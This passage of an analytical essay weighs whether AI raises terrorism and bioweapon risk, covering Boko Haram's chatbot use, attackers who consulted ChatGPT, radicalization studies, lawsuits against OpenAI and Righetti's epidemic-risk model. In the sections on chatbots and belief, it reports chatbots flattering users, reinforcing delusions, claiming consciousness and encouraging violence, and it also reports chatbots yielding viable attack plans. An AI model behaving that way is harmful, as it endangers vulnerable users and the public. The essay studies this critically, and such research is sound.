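Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and, as HSToday points out, she does not claim that any attacks would have been impossible without it. She does write that improvements in recruitment, intelligence and purchasing together "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks. AI was only one of several things that changed at once. The foreign jihadists who taught commanders to use chatbots came through networks that had long carried knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics, so some of the gains may have come from the teachers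 rather than the chatbots. Former fighters may also credit chatbots with lessons they learned from losing 60 men. But members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts, so they probably did not invent the basic story.

The evidence is also fairly old. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) says she conducted the interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, but most of the AI use they covered dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then. The models have become much more capable too.

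What Boko Haram used AI for matters more to the question of motive than how much it gained. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people, so the group had no general reluctance to kill. It had access to several leading models, staff to use them and foreign technical help, and it put all of this into conventional weapons. Some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, but saying so in an interview takes far less commitment than working on one for a month. The group may have lacked interest or laboratories, or guns and bombs may already have been serving its purposes. In any case, adopting AI did not by itself lead the group towards using disease as a weapon.

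### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On New Year's Day 2025, an American special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck as it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense by the defence analyst Ryan Brobst. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public. Given his military training, he could probably have built the device without ChatGPT.

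In May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. They also charged another man with sending him materials, so he seems to have had human help. He had complained that he was brought into the world without his consent. Few other attackers known to have used AI have held beliefs so close to the ones Torres collected.

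*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) discusses the Las Vegas case and two others. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at his school. In New York, a man accused of throwing a home-made explosive device onto subway tracks told police he had "used AI" to make it. Wells, a security consultant who used to head research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, found no public case in which AI provided an ability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. He also doubts that at least two of the three incidents were terrorism.

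Later cases are similar. A Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. Indian investigators say a man accused over the Delhi bombing of November 2025 used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making rockets. They link him to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. The bomb exploded in a car, so it isn't clear that either source contributed to the deaths.

Police records showing that an attacker used a chatbot are weak evidence that it helped. If half the adults in a country use chatbots, about half the attackers will have used one even if chatbots give them no advantage. Many will have asked it about their plans, much as earlier attackers used search engines. For this reason, Wells expects AI to appear in more and more terrorism prosecutions, even if it doesn't make terrorists more capable. A better test would be whether attackers who used AI failed less often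 or killed more people than similar attackers who didn't.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, an article by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, collects several attacks and foiled plots in which people used AI for planning. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which draws on that article, concludes that there is still little evidence that AI improved the results. It also points out that an attacker with a good plan still has to get materials, build something that works and use it before anyone notices.

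### No confirmed biological case

No violent actor is publicly confirmed to have used AI to make a biological weapon. The closest evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) says the company flagged five instances of biological work with potential weapons applications between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic did not claim that the users meant any harm.

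The five instances in nine months are hard to interpret because a company usually can't tell why a user is asking a question. If all five users had been would-be attackers seeking an epidemic weapon, one company would have found more of them in nine months than the two or three that Righetti's central rates imply for the whole world in a year. It is much more likely that some or all of them had legitimate reasons, because research on vaccines and treatments often involves the same questions as research on weapons.

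The true number of malicious users could also be higher than five. Anthropic sees only its own service, and someone with a serious plan may use another company's model or ask questions that each look harmless. The report therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for how many people have the motive.

In his annual speech in October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that AI could help people make destructive biological weapons but that this had not yet happened, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). His statement is better evidence than a lack of news reports, because he has access to secret intelligence as well as public cases. He was also warning about AI and announcing a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, so he had every reason to mention a biological case if MI5 knew of one and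 could discuss it. But his statement can't rule out an attempt that nobody detected, such as Aum's early attacks.

### Slow adoption or hidden adoption?

Wells wrote in September 2025 that extremists' use of AI was "largely ad hoc and experimental", whereas organised criminals had quickly taken it up for fraud, fake identities and cybercrime. A lack of money or skill can't fully explain why extremists were slower, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. Ageing leaders and rigid hierarchies can't fully explain it either, since long-established criminal groups had adopted AI too. Ideology may have held some extremists back. Wells also suggests that groups in the countries worst affected by terrorism may have found that their existing methods worked well enough.

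Juelich's study greatly weakens Wells's claim that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI, at least for insurgents with foreign support. Boko Haram was training commanders to use AI two years before Wells wrote, and outsiders who relied on public cases didn't know. Propaganda is easy to find because groups want people to see it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot in a forest camp leaves no public trace. Wells may still be right that AI has not given terrorists abilities they couldn't have got in other ways.

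Juelich argues that terrorist groups recognised what AI could do for them well before governments took the danger seriously. She notes that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots in 2026. She expects other groups to follow Boko Haram, and thinks the Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other branches because it routinely spreads technical knowledge among them. This is plausible, but she interviewed members of only one movement.

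MI5 is also more worried than Wells. Its head, McCallum, said that terrorists were already using AI to improve their ability to attack (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). He was particularly concerned that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain capability if governments did not limit the technology effectively. Amodei has a similar fear about unskilled people, but McCallum did not say how many such actors there are or what they want to do.

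In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent without producing many sophisticated attacks. Untrained people often fail because they panic, plan badly or make mistakes under stress, and better information only partly solves these problems. An ambitious operation also needs money, experience and people who trust one another. Byman and Subrahmanian think much of the alarm rests on worst-case speculation rather than on anything terrorists have done.

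Boko Haram already had most of what Byman and Subrahmanian say AI can't provide, including commanders, money, combat experience and a steady supply of recruits. That may be why its members reported larger gains from AI than anyone has shown for lone attackers. On this evidence, AI may help an established group more than a beginner, which is the opposite of the usual fear about chatbots. The comparison is rough, because a group that fights every week can try out advice many times, while most lone attackers get only one chance.

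Bergen cites Byman and Subrahmanian with approval but expects AI to do more to bring pathogens within terrorists' reach. Attacks with bombs and drones can't show who is right about pathogens.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Juelich co-wrote with Stephen Casper and others in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. It also examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute. Specific predictions improve on the vague warnings of the early 2000s, but these can be checked only after such an attack. Ten years without one would not count against them, so they can't help decide whether enough people have the motive.

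### If every weapon gets easier

Olvera observes that AI also helps with guns and bombs, which matters because attackers compare weapons. If AI makes all of them easier to the same degree, disease becomes no more attractive than it was. CSIS applies similar reasoning to groups, which have to weigh any new system against methods they already know will work. On this argument, AI would make familiar attacks more frequent or more deadly without making biological ones more popular, and Boko Haram's behaviour fits that prediction.

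AI would do serious harm even if it only made conventional attacks deadlier. The Global Terrorism Database records an average of nearly 6,800 deaths a year between 1970 and 2019. If AI made such attacks 10% deadlier, about 680 more people would die each year, which is more than the 546 known deaths that START attributes to chemical, biological and radiological attacks over 35 years.

Brobst argues that this is the most likely way for AI to cause deaths through terrorism, and that AI companies neglect it because they focus on CBRN weapons. He compares the 14 people killed in San Bernardino, California, in 2015 with the 130 killed in Paris the same year, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. But the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while the Islamic State sent a team to Paris that included men who had fought in Syria.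 A chatbot could have improved the couple's plan but not given them eight accomplices or combat experience.

The relative-cost argument depends on how much AI helps with each weapon. In the invented example below, a bomb plot takes four months without AI and a biological project takes 40. The last two columns show how the number of people who persist to the end would change if, as Righetti assumes, it halved each time a project's length doubled. The number of people who start each kind of project is the same in every row, and nobody switches weapons.

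| Effect of AI | Months for a bomb | Months for a biological weapon | Bomb plots finished | Biological projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Halves both | 2 | 20 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Helps mainly with bombs | 2 | 36 | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| Helps mainly with biology | 3 | 10 | 1.3 times | 4 times |

If AI halves the time needed to build either weapon, a biological weapon still takes ten times as long as a bomb, so a bomber has no new reason to switch. But twice as many people finish their biological projects, because those who already wanted that weapon need less patience. The argument from relative difficulty therefore addresses whether attackers will change weapons, but it doesn't show that those who have already chosen disease will keep failing.

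When AI helps mainly with biology, the argument fails altogether. The biological project then takes about three times as long as the bomb, instead of ten times as long. Some bombers might switch, and in that case the number of finished biological projects would rise more than fourfold.

The third case was probably the closest to reality with the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant benefit in the laboratory, while written advice and planning help are useful for any kind of attack. Companies have also built their strongest safeguards around biological and chemical weapons, so attackers who use models with those safeguards can get help more easily with conventional weapons than with biological or chemical ones. Better surveillance should have a similar effect. CSIS expects AI to help the authorities spot suspicious purchases and connect scattered information,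 which would hinder long projects most.

This could change as models improve, because the easy weapons have less room to get easier. A system that could guide a beginner through practical laboratory work could save much more time on a biological project than on a bomb plot. Anthropic already treats one of its models as possibly able to give meaningful help of this kind. How much the total time would fall depends on how many of the remaining obstacles have nothing to do with knowledge.

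The argument also fails for anyone with a goal that only a disease can achieve. CSIS sees the bigger biological danger in cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death or the end of the world and have no supporters to protect. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", who it says act mainly out of hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse. But most people in that category don't need a disease to act on their hatred. The Palm Springs bomber objected to human birth in general, yet he attacked a single, obviously symbolic clinic with a weapon that worked immediately.

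By contrast, no number of bombs or rifles could have done what the founders of RISE wanted, so making those weapons easier to use would not have drawn them away from using disease as a weapon.

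## Could AI change how many people want to attack?

RISE's founders wanted to cause an epidemic decades before AI could have helped them, but AI might still change how many people want to attack. It might increase the number by making an attack look achievable, feeding delusions and extremist beliefs, spreading the idea of an attack, or putting people out of work. It might also reduce the number, since a chatbot can produce arguments against a belief as well as for it. People who say that motive limits attacks usually assume that the number will stay about the same, whatever AI can do.

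### Wanting what seems possible

Some people who want to kill on a large scale never start because they expect to fail. Righetti accounts for them in the scenario where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning. In this scenario, the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work rises from 1% to 11%, and their radicalization rate doubles. Among people without a science degree, the share who could do the work rises tenfold, and the radicalization rate also doubles. Biology PhDs become twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but their radicalization rate stays the same. Righetti therefore assumes that motive responds only weakly to better odds. These figures are his own estimates, and he suggests that later work could formally model the link between the chance of success and the willingness to try.

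The best historical evidence is al-Zawahiri's memo, which concerns biological weapons directly. Righetti also notes that al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of a plan to use several aircraft as weapons because of its "scale and complexity". In both cases the leaders already wanted to kill many Americans, and their view of what was feasible influenced how they tried to do it. Two decisions by one organisation are thin evidence, and neither shows that an easier weapon would make a peaceful person want to kill.

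People may also misjudge what AI can do. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, confidence in AI grew only among the people who couldn't use it. Someone who has only read about AI and biological weapons might therefore start a project that AI can't help him finish. Public warnings could encourage him, as American warnings encouraged al-Zawahiri. He would probably fail, but he might then turn to a bomb, as some of the plotters in Binder's records did.

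### Chatbots and belief

Experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds in either direction. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on average after GPT-4o argued for it. Belief fell by a similar amount when GPT-4o argued against the theory. Very large changes were more common when it argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

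Chatbots can also influence users just by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in which a flattering chatbot made users more convinced that they were right in a personal quarrel and less willing to repair the relationship. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, is concerned about how such agreement affects people who are already unstable. Unlike the film that obsessed John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, or the novel that obsessed Mark Chapman, who killed John Lennon, a chatbot can reply to the person obsessed with it.

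These experiments didn't measure violence, and Varga notes in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) that the overwhelming majority of people with radical views never act on them, partly because family and friends push back. He argues that conversations with an agreeable chatbot reduce this resistance. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) did measure support for violence, but its subjects were AI agents, so it is very weak evidence about people. Persuasion made the agents' beliefs more extreme, yet their support for violent protest fell at first and ended only slightly higher than in the control group.

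Evidence from real conversations is more worrying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper is inconsistent about how often they encouraged it, giving a third of cases in its introduction and 17% in its results.

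One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards. This grievance could not have existed without a chatbot, so the case is unusually good evidence that AI can create a motive for violence. But the man wanted to kill particular people, and nothing suggests that he considered using a disease as a weapon. The researchers looked specifically for people who had been harmed, so we can't tell from their sample how common such cases are.

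Some newer models behave better, but progress has been uneven. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 589 excerpts from conversations of this kind and compared their replies with the originals. They found no reliable link between a model's release date and how often it behaved in ways that feed delusions. GPT-4o endorsed delusions, claimed to be conscious or did something similar in about half of its replies, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. The original chatbots had facilitated harm in 11.7% of replies. Some versions of GPT-5.4 never did, but one version of Grok 4.20 did so in 11.6%. Part of the gap between the original and new replies arose because the researchers picked conversations that had gone badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it facilitated harm in only 6.7% when they tested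 it again. Safeguards also weakened in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten chatbots with antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant prompts and rated about 1,800 replies for risk. About 3% of replies from mainstream systems were high risk, compared with 90% (162 of 180) from Arya, a chatbot made by the fringe platform Gab. The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on. High-risk replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence. Many people who choose Arya probably hold extreme views already, so it may do more to confirm such views than to create them.

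No study has followed ordinary users for long enough to see whether chatbots make any of them violent. RSIS's *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* finds a "significant empirical gap" even on how chatbots present ideological ideas to people with no extremist intent. CSIS points out that people have often joined extremist movements through friends, relatives and recruiters, and that a chatbot could play a similar part. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly produced a guide to using chatbots to radicalize recruits. But most isolated people never become terrorists. Most movements also have political reasons to avoid using disease as a weapon, so chatbots that won converts for them would mainly produce more gunmen and bombers.

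### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several governments say that chatbots have already encouraged violence. In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT facilitates and encourages self-harm and violence while the company falsely assures users that it is safe (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*). OpenAI replied that its products include protections for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age (Sky News, *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI*, 2026).

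Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Iowa accuses ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan attacks, including mass shootings. OpenAI said it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

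These are allegations, and even a victory for the eight states might not settle whether chatbots create motives. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they could win by showing that OpenAI misled its customers about safety, without proving that ChatGPT made anybody violent. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks, but some or all of them may have already decided to attack, in which case the chatbots could have helped with planning without creating the motive.

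### Copycats and COVID-19

Publicity can spread violence without any change in the available weapons. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation. He also notes that people with no connection to a group carried out about half of the attacks in the surge of jihadist violence in the West in the 2010s. The war in Syria and the Islamic State's appeals to followers contributed to that surge, so imitation can't explain all of it. Still, the surge and the spread of vehicle attacks after Nice are together fairly strong evidence that the number of people who attack can rise quickly.

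The evidence about biological weapons is more reassuring. COVID-19 showed how much damage an epidemic can do, and it dominated the news for two years. Yet RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons*, which examined the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, judged that either group was unlikely to pursue such weapons, though the chance was "not zero". START's records also show no later surge in biological plots. This suggests that news of a deadly disease is not enough to inspire attackers.

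But nobody started the pandemic as an act of terrorism. Unlike the Nice attack, it gave potential attackers no one to imitate, and it didn't show that one man could start an epidemic. RAND thought the two groups were unlikely to pursue biological weapons because the work was difficult and easier alternatives were available, and AI might make the work less difficult. A lone actor with no supporters to protect might also have reacted differently to the pandemic without anyone noticing.

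AI could also help an idea reach more people by making propaganda cheaper to produce, translate and tailor to its audience. CSIS reports that the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan has used AI to make fake news bulletins, including after the 2024 Moscow concert hall attack. CSIS also observes that most propaganda fails. A first successful biological attack would probably attract enormous coverage even if nobody used AI to promote it.

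### Lost jobs

Olvera suggests that people "deeply destabilized by large economic shifts" might become interested in biological weapons, but she offers no evidence for this. Gambetta and Hertog's work on engineers makes the idea somewhat plausible, since they attribute some graduates' militancy partly to disappointed career hopes. But those graduates joined movements that fought with guns and bombs.

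The effect would also have to be very large to matter much. Suppose 20 million people without science degrees lost their jobs to AI and became ten times as likely to start work on an epidemic weapon. At Righetti's central rate, about two of them would start each year instead of one every five years. The worldwide number of people starting each year would rise from between two and three to between four and five, and nearly all the additional people would lack the necessary skill. Unemployed biologists would be more dangerous because they would need the least help. If Amodei is right that a promising career restrains skilled people, biologists who lost their careers would also lose that restraint.

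### Talking people out of it

Chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories soon after acts of political violence, when few facts were available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Talking with a chatbot that argued against the theories reduced belief by about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with talking about an unrelated subject. In the Kirk experiment, they also measured support for political violence. The conversation had no effect on it, perhaps because support was already very low. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots can reduce hostility between political parties, for example when a chatbot presented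 as an opponent agrees with the user.

The participants were members of the public, not people planning to kill, so these studies are weak evidence that a chatbot could dissuade an attacker. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) finds little evidence that existing online efforts to prevent extremism have lasting effects. Dukić and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because one mainstream model, Claude, consistently calmed conversations and recognised signs of radicalization. A chatbot can also refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, which might prevent some attacks by people who intend to die. However, many users in the chat logs had repeated crises, and Moore and colleagues doubt that giving out phone numbers is enough for everyone.

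An AI model's refusal to help may discourage someone whose interest depends on the project being easy, but it doesn't remove a grievance, and the person can try another model.

### Plots that conversations reveal

Lone attackers often tell people about their plans. Studies that Righetti cites found that 76% leaked something and 26% revealed specific intentions. If an attacker confides in a chatbot, the company that runs it may find out about a plot that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

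In June 2025, eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Varga, who draws on news reports and lawsuits. The lawsuits allege that several employees recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's leaders judged the threat not "imminent and credible" and only closed the account. The shooter opened another account and later killed eight people. OpenAI says that under its new rules it would report such an account to the police. The case is good evidence that companies can spot some attackers months in advance, although Varga has an interest in this conclusion, having developed a product for monitoring AI conversations.

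Chatbots could also make plots harder to discover. Recruits exposed RISE, and a plotter who relies on AI needs fewer recruits. Whether the authorities learn more or less overall depends on whether AI companies notice and report what human confidants would have noticed.

False alarms limit how much companies can report. Suppose ten of a service's 100 million users are planning a mass killing, and its filter catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. The company would then have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people, more than 1,000 for each plotter the filter catches. CSIS warns that governments might trust such systems too much and build surveillance that they later use for political control. Companies also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. In May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generation models for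 download, and a person who spends months planning an attack has time to find one.

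## If motive is rare, can added capability still raise the risk?

Even if AI never made anyone more violent, it could help people who already want to attack. Suppose 20 people a decade are determined to cause an epidemic, and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, they would carry out 0.2 successful attacks a decade, or one every 50 years. If help from AI raised each person's chance to 10%, the average would rise tenfold to two a decade, even though the motive was just as rare. The number of determined people only limits the maximum, which is 20 successful attacks a decade if each person gets one attempt.

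If there were only two such people a decade, the increase would still be tenfold, from an average of one attack every 500 years to one every 50. The rarity of the motive therefore affects the size of the risk, but not how many times larger AI could make it.

### Multiplying, or taking the smaller number

People who think a shortage of motive makes AI harmless assume that the number of attacks equals the smaller of two totals, the people who want to attack and the people who can. If that were true, and 20 people wanted to attack while tens of thousands could, teaching the skill to more people would not lead to more attacks.

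A lone actor needs both the motive and the skill himself, because a peaceful biologist's skill is no use to a stranger who wants to kill. The number of such people is the number with the motive multiplied by the share of them who have the skill, and AI could raise that share. A group is somewhat less constrained, because a leader such as Asahara can recruit people with the skills he lacks.

The workshop model also implies that when skill is plentiful, nearly everyone who seriously wants to attack will succeed. Aum and al-Qaeda both wanted biological weapons and failed to make one that worked. Skill was clearly not plentiful for groups like them, however many biologists there were elsewhere.

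*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the harm from AI misuse by multiplying, in this case the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm each success does. It breaks the chance of success into a series of obstacles, and notes that a big improvement at one may achieve little while another remains. For example, suppose half of attackers get past one obstacle and 1% of those get past the next, so 0.5% succeed overall. An AI system that removed the easier obstacle completely would only double the success rate, while one that let 10% past the harder obstacle would raise it tenfold.

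Anterola and colleagues don't expect this protection to last, because they think automation is already weakening some of the obstacles that advice alone can't remove. The protection is also weaker than it looks if attackers have several ways around the same obstacle.

### Righetti's calculation

Righetti applies this kind of multiplication to people who act alone or in very small groups. He compares the present with a scenario where AI is a good coach for both laboratory work and planning. AI meets that standard if it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Hong and colleagues' trial found nothing close to this with the models of mid-2025. The scenario also assumes no further safeguards.

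These are the central values he uses:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory skill, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share with the laboratory skill, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Share of those whom nothing else stops | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Starts per million people a year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
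| Starts per million people a year, AI scenario | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Righetti's summary labels the fourth row as the share who would "still be caught or stopped", but this must be a mistake. His results follow only if the row is the share who are not caught or stopped, and his detailed discussion treats it as a success rate.

One percent of the 20 million science graduates is 200,000, and a third of those, about 66,000, could get past every obstacle. If 0.03 per million of them start work on a release each year, one will succeed every 500 years on average. In the AI scenario, about 726,000 graduates could get past every obstacle. That would mean a release every 46 years at the same rate of starting, or every 23 years at the doubled rate. Righetti then assumes that one release in five grows into an epidemic, and that such an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

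Righetti keeps the share of people whom nothing else stops the same, even though AI would also help with planning. He reasons that the few graduates who can do the laboratory work today are unusually able, so they are also good at the other tasks. The people AI would add are more ordinary, and he assumes that their lower ability roughly cancels out the help they get.

Righetti's main results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each number at random from its plausible range, multiplies the draws together, and repeats this 100,000 times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the same procedure for other kinds of AI misuse, with experts supplying the ranges. In Righetti's simulation, the number of people able to make a known virus and get past the other obstacles rises from 89,000 today to 981,000 in the AI scenario. The yearly chance of an epidemic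 rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The ranges are very wide. In the AI scenario, the yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.15% to nearly 13%, so the bottom of that range equals today's central estimate.

Multiplying the central values directly gives about 152,000 capable people at baseline instead of 89,000, and a 1.4% yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario instead of 1.05%. Part of the gap arises because Righetti's detailed tables use 26% where his summary uses 33%. Using 26% lowers the yearly chance to 1.14%. The headline figures are also medians, which a few very bad draws hardly affect. This matters most for deaths, since 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000, nearly twice the headline figure.

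### More skill or more motive?

Righetti raises both skill and motive in the AI scenario, so his headline result doesn't show the effect of skill alone. His central values let us separate the two. The table gives the expected number of successful releases in 1,000 years, followed by the yearly chance of an epidemic.

| | Baseline | More skill, same motive | More skill and more motive |
|---|---|---|---|
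| Biology PhDs | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Science graduates | 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Others | 0.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| All releases | 8.7 | 40.4 | 68.8 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.17% | 0.81% | 1.4% |

In Righetti's model, greater skill alone makes an epidemic about 4.7 times as likely. Adding the assumed rise in motive makes it about eight times as likely. The rise in motive alone would increase the risk by only 30%, because Righetti assumes that motive doubles only among people without a biology PhD, few of whom could succeed at present. Most of the added risk in the model therefore comes from helping people who would have tried anyway.

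The likely attacker also changes. Biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk at baseline but only 18% in the AI scenario. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), an earlier risk model, has a similar result. When an attack takes many steps, the attacker is probably someone powerful, even though there are far more weaker actors. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

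In the simulation, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to start. If biology PhDs were no more likely to start than science graduates, the baseline risk would be about 0.06% a year, and the increase in skill alone would multiply it by nine.

Added skill would still raise the risk about ninefold if the motive were much rarer. If the lower rate in Righetti's appendix, one person in a billion a year, applied to everybody, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.003% to about 0.03%. Even the higher figure is far below his central estimate for the present.

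Large increases in both motive and capability would be much worse than an increase in either alone. Righetti's expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their radicalization rate rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. But one per million is more than 30 times his central rate, and no evidence suggests that AI would increase radicalization that much.

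In other risk models, too, AI affects more than attackers' skill. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that AI help with planning will probably increase both the number of attempted terrorist attacks and their success rate, but does not estimate by how much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that AI already raises the risk in seven of nine kinds of cyberattack. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage all contribute to the increase, and none dominates. Cybercrime is only loosely comparable to mass-casualty attacks, because a cybercriminal can try thousands of times at little cost.

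### What other forecasters expect

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to read a draft of his work and make their own estimates. He picked experts whose published views differed, and suggested that everyone spend about five hours on the task. Their median estimates were close to his, though somewhat lower for the AI scenario. The table compares these estimates with two surveys about a broader event, any human-caused epidemic, including accidental ones.

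| Who estimated | Event | Baseline, per year | With more capable AI, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone actor, 10,000 deaths or more | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| All 11 reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The six experts among them | Same | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 46 experts, 2025 survey | Epidemic caused by people, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| 77 forecasters, survey on the laboratory trial | Outbreak caused by people, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 1.3% |

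The reviewers disagreed more than the medians suggest, and some of their ranges didn't overlap. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalize, and two thought they were more likely to. Three considered raising the radicalization rate in the AI scenario but decided against it, one because it seemed "too speculative". If they are right to leave the rate unchanged, the middle column of the earlier table applies, with a yearly risk of 0.81%.

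The experts' answers also don't fit together well. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Epidemics would have to become much milder for both to be true, so it is more likely that medians from six people are erratic.

The 2025 survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The 1.25% is the median expert estimate for a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus. The survey's estimates are only roughly comparable with Righetti's, because its higher death threshold should make them lower and its inclusion of accidents should make them higher.

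The agreement between these groups is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own estimates. He also co-wrote the full study of the survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), although he says he didn't know the survey's median estimate of the baseline risk when he made his own.

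The survey also shows how hard it is to forecast how a new capability would affect risk. The median expert thought the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect this before 2030, but o3 did it within months. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, the median estimate was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning that the laboratory trial had found no benefit. The two surveys had mostly different participants, so individuals may not have changed their minds, but forecasters seem to have been much less worried by the test result after it happened than when it was hypothetical.

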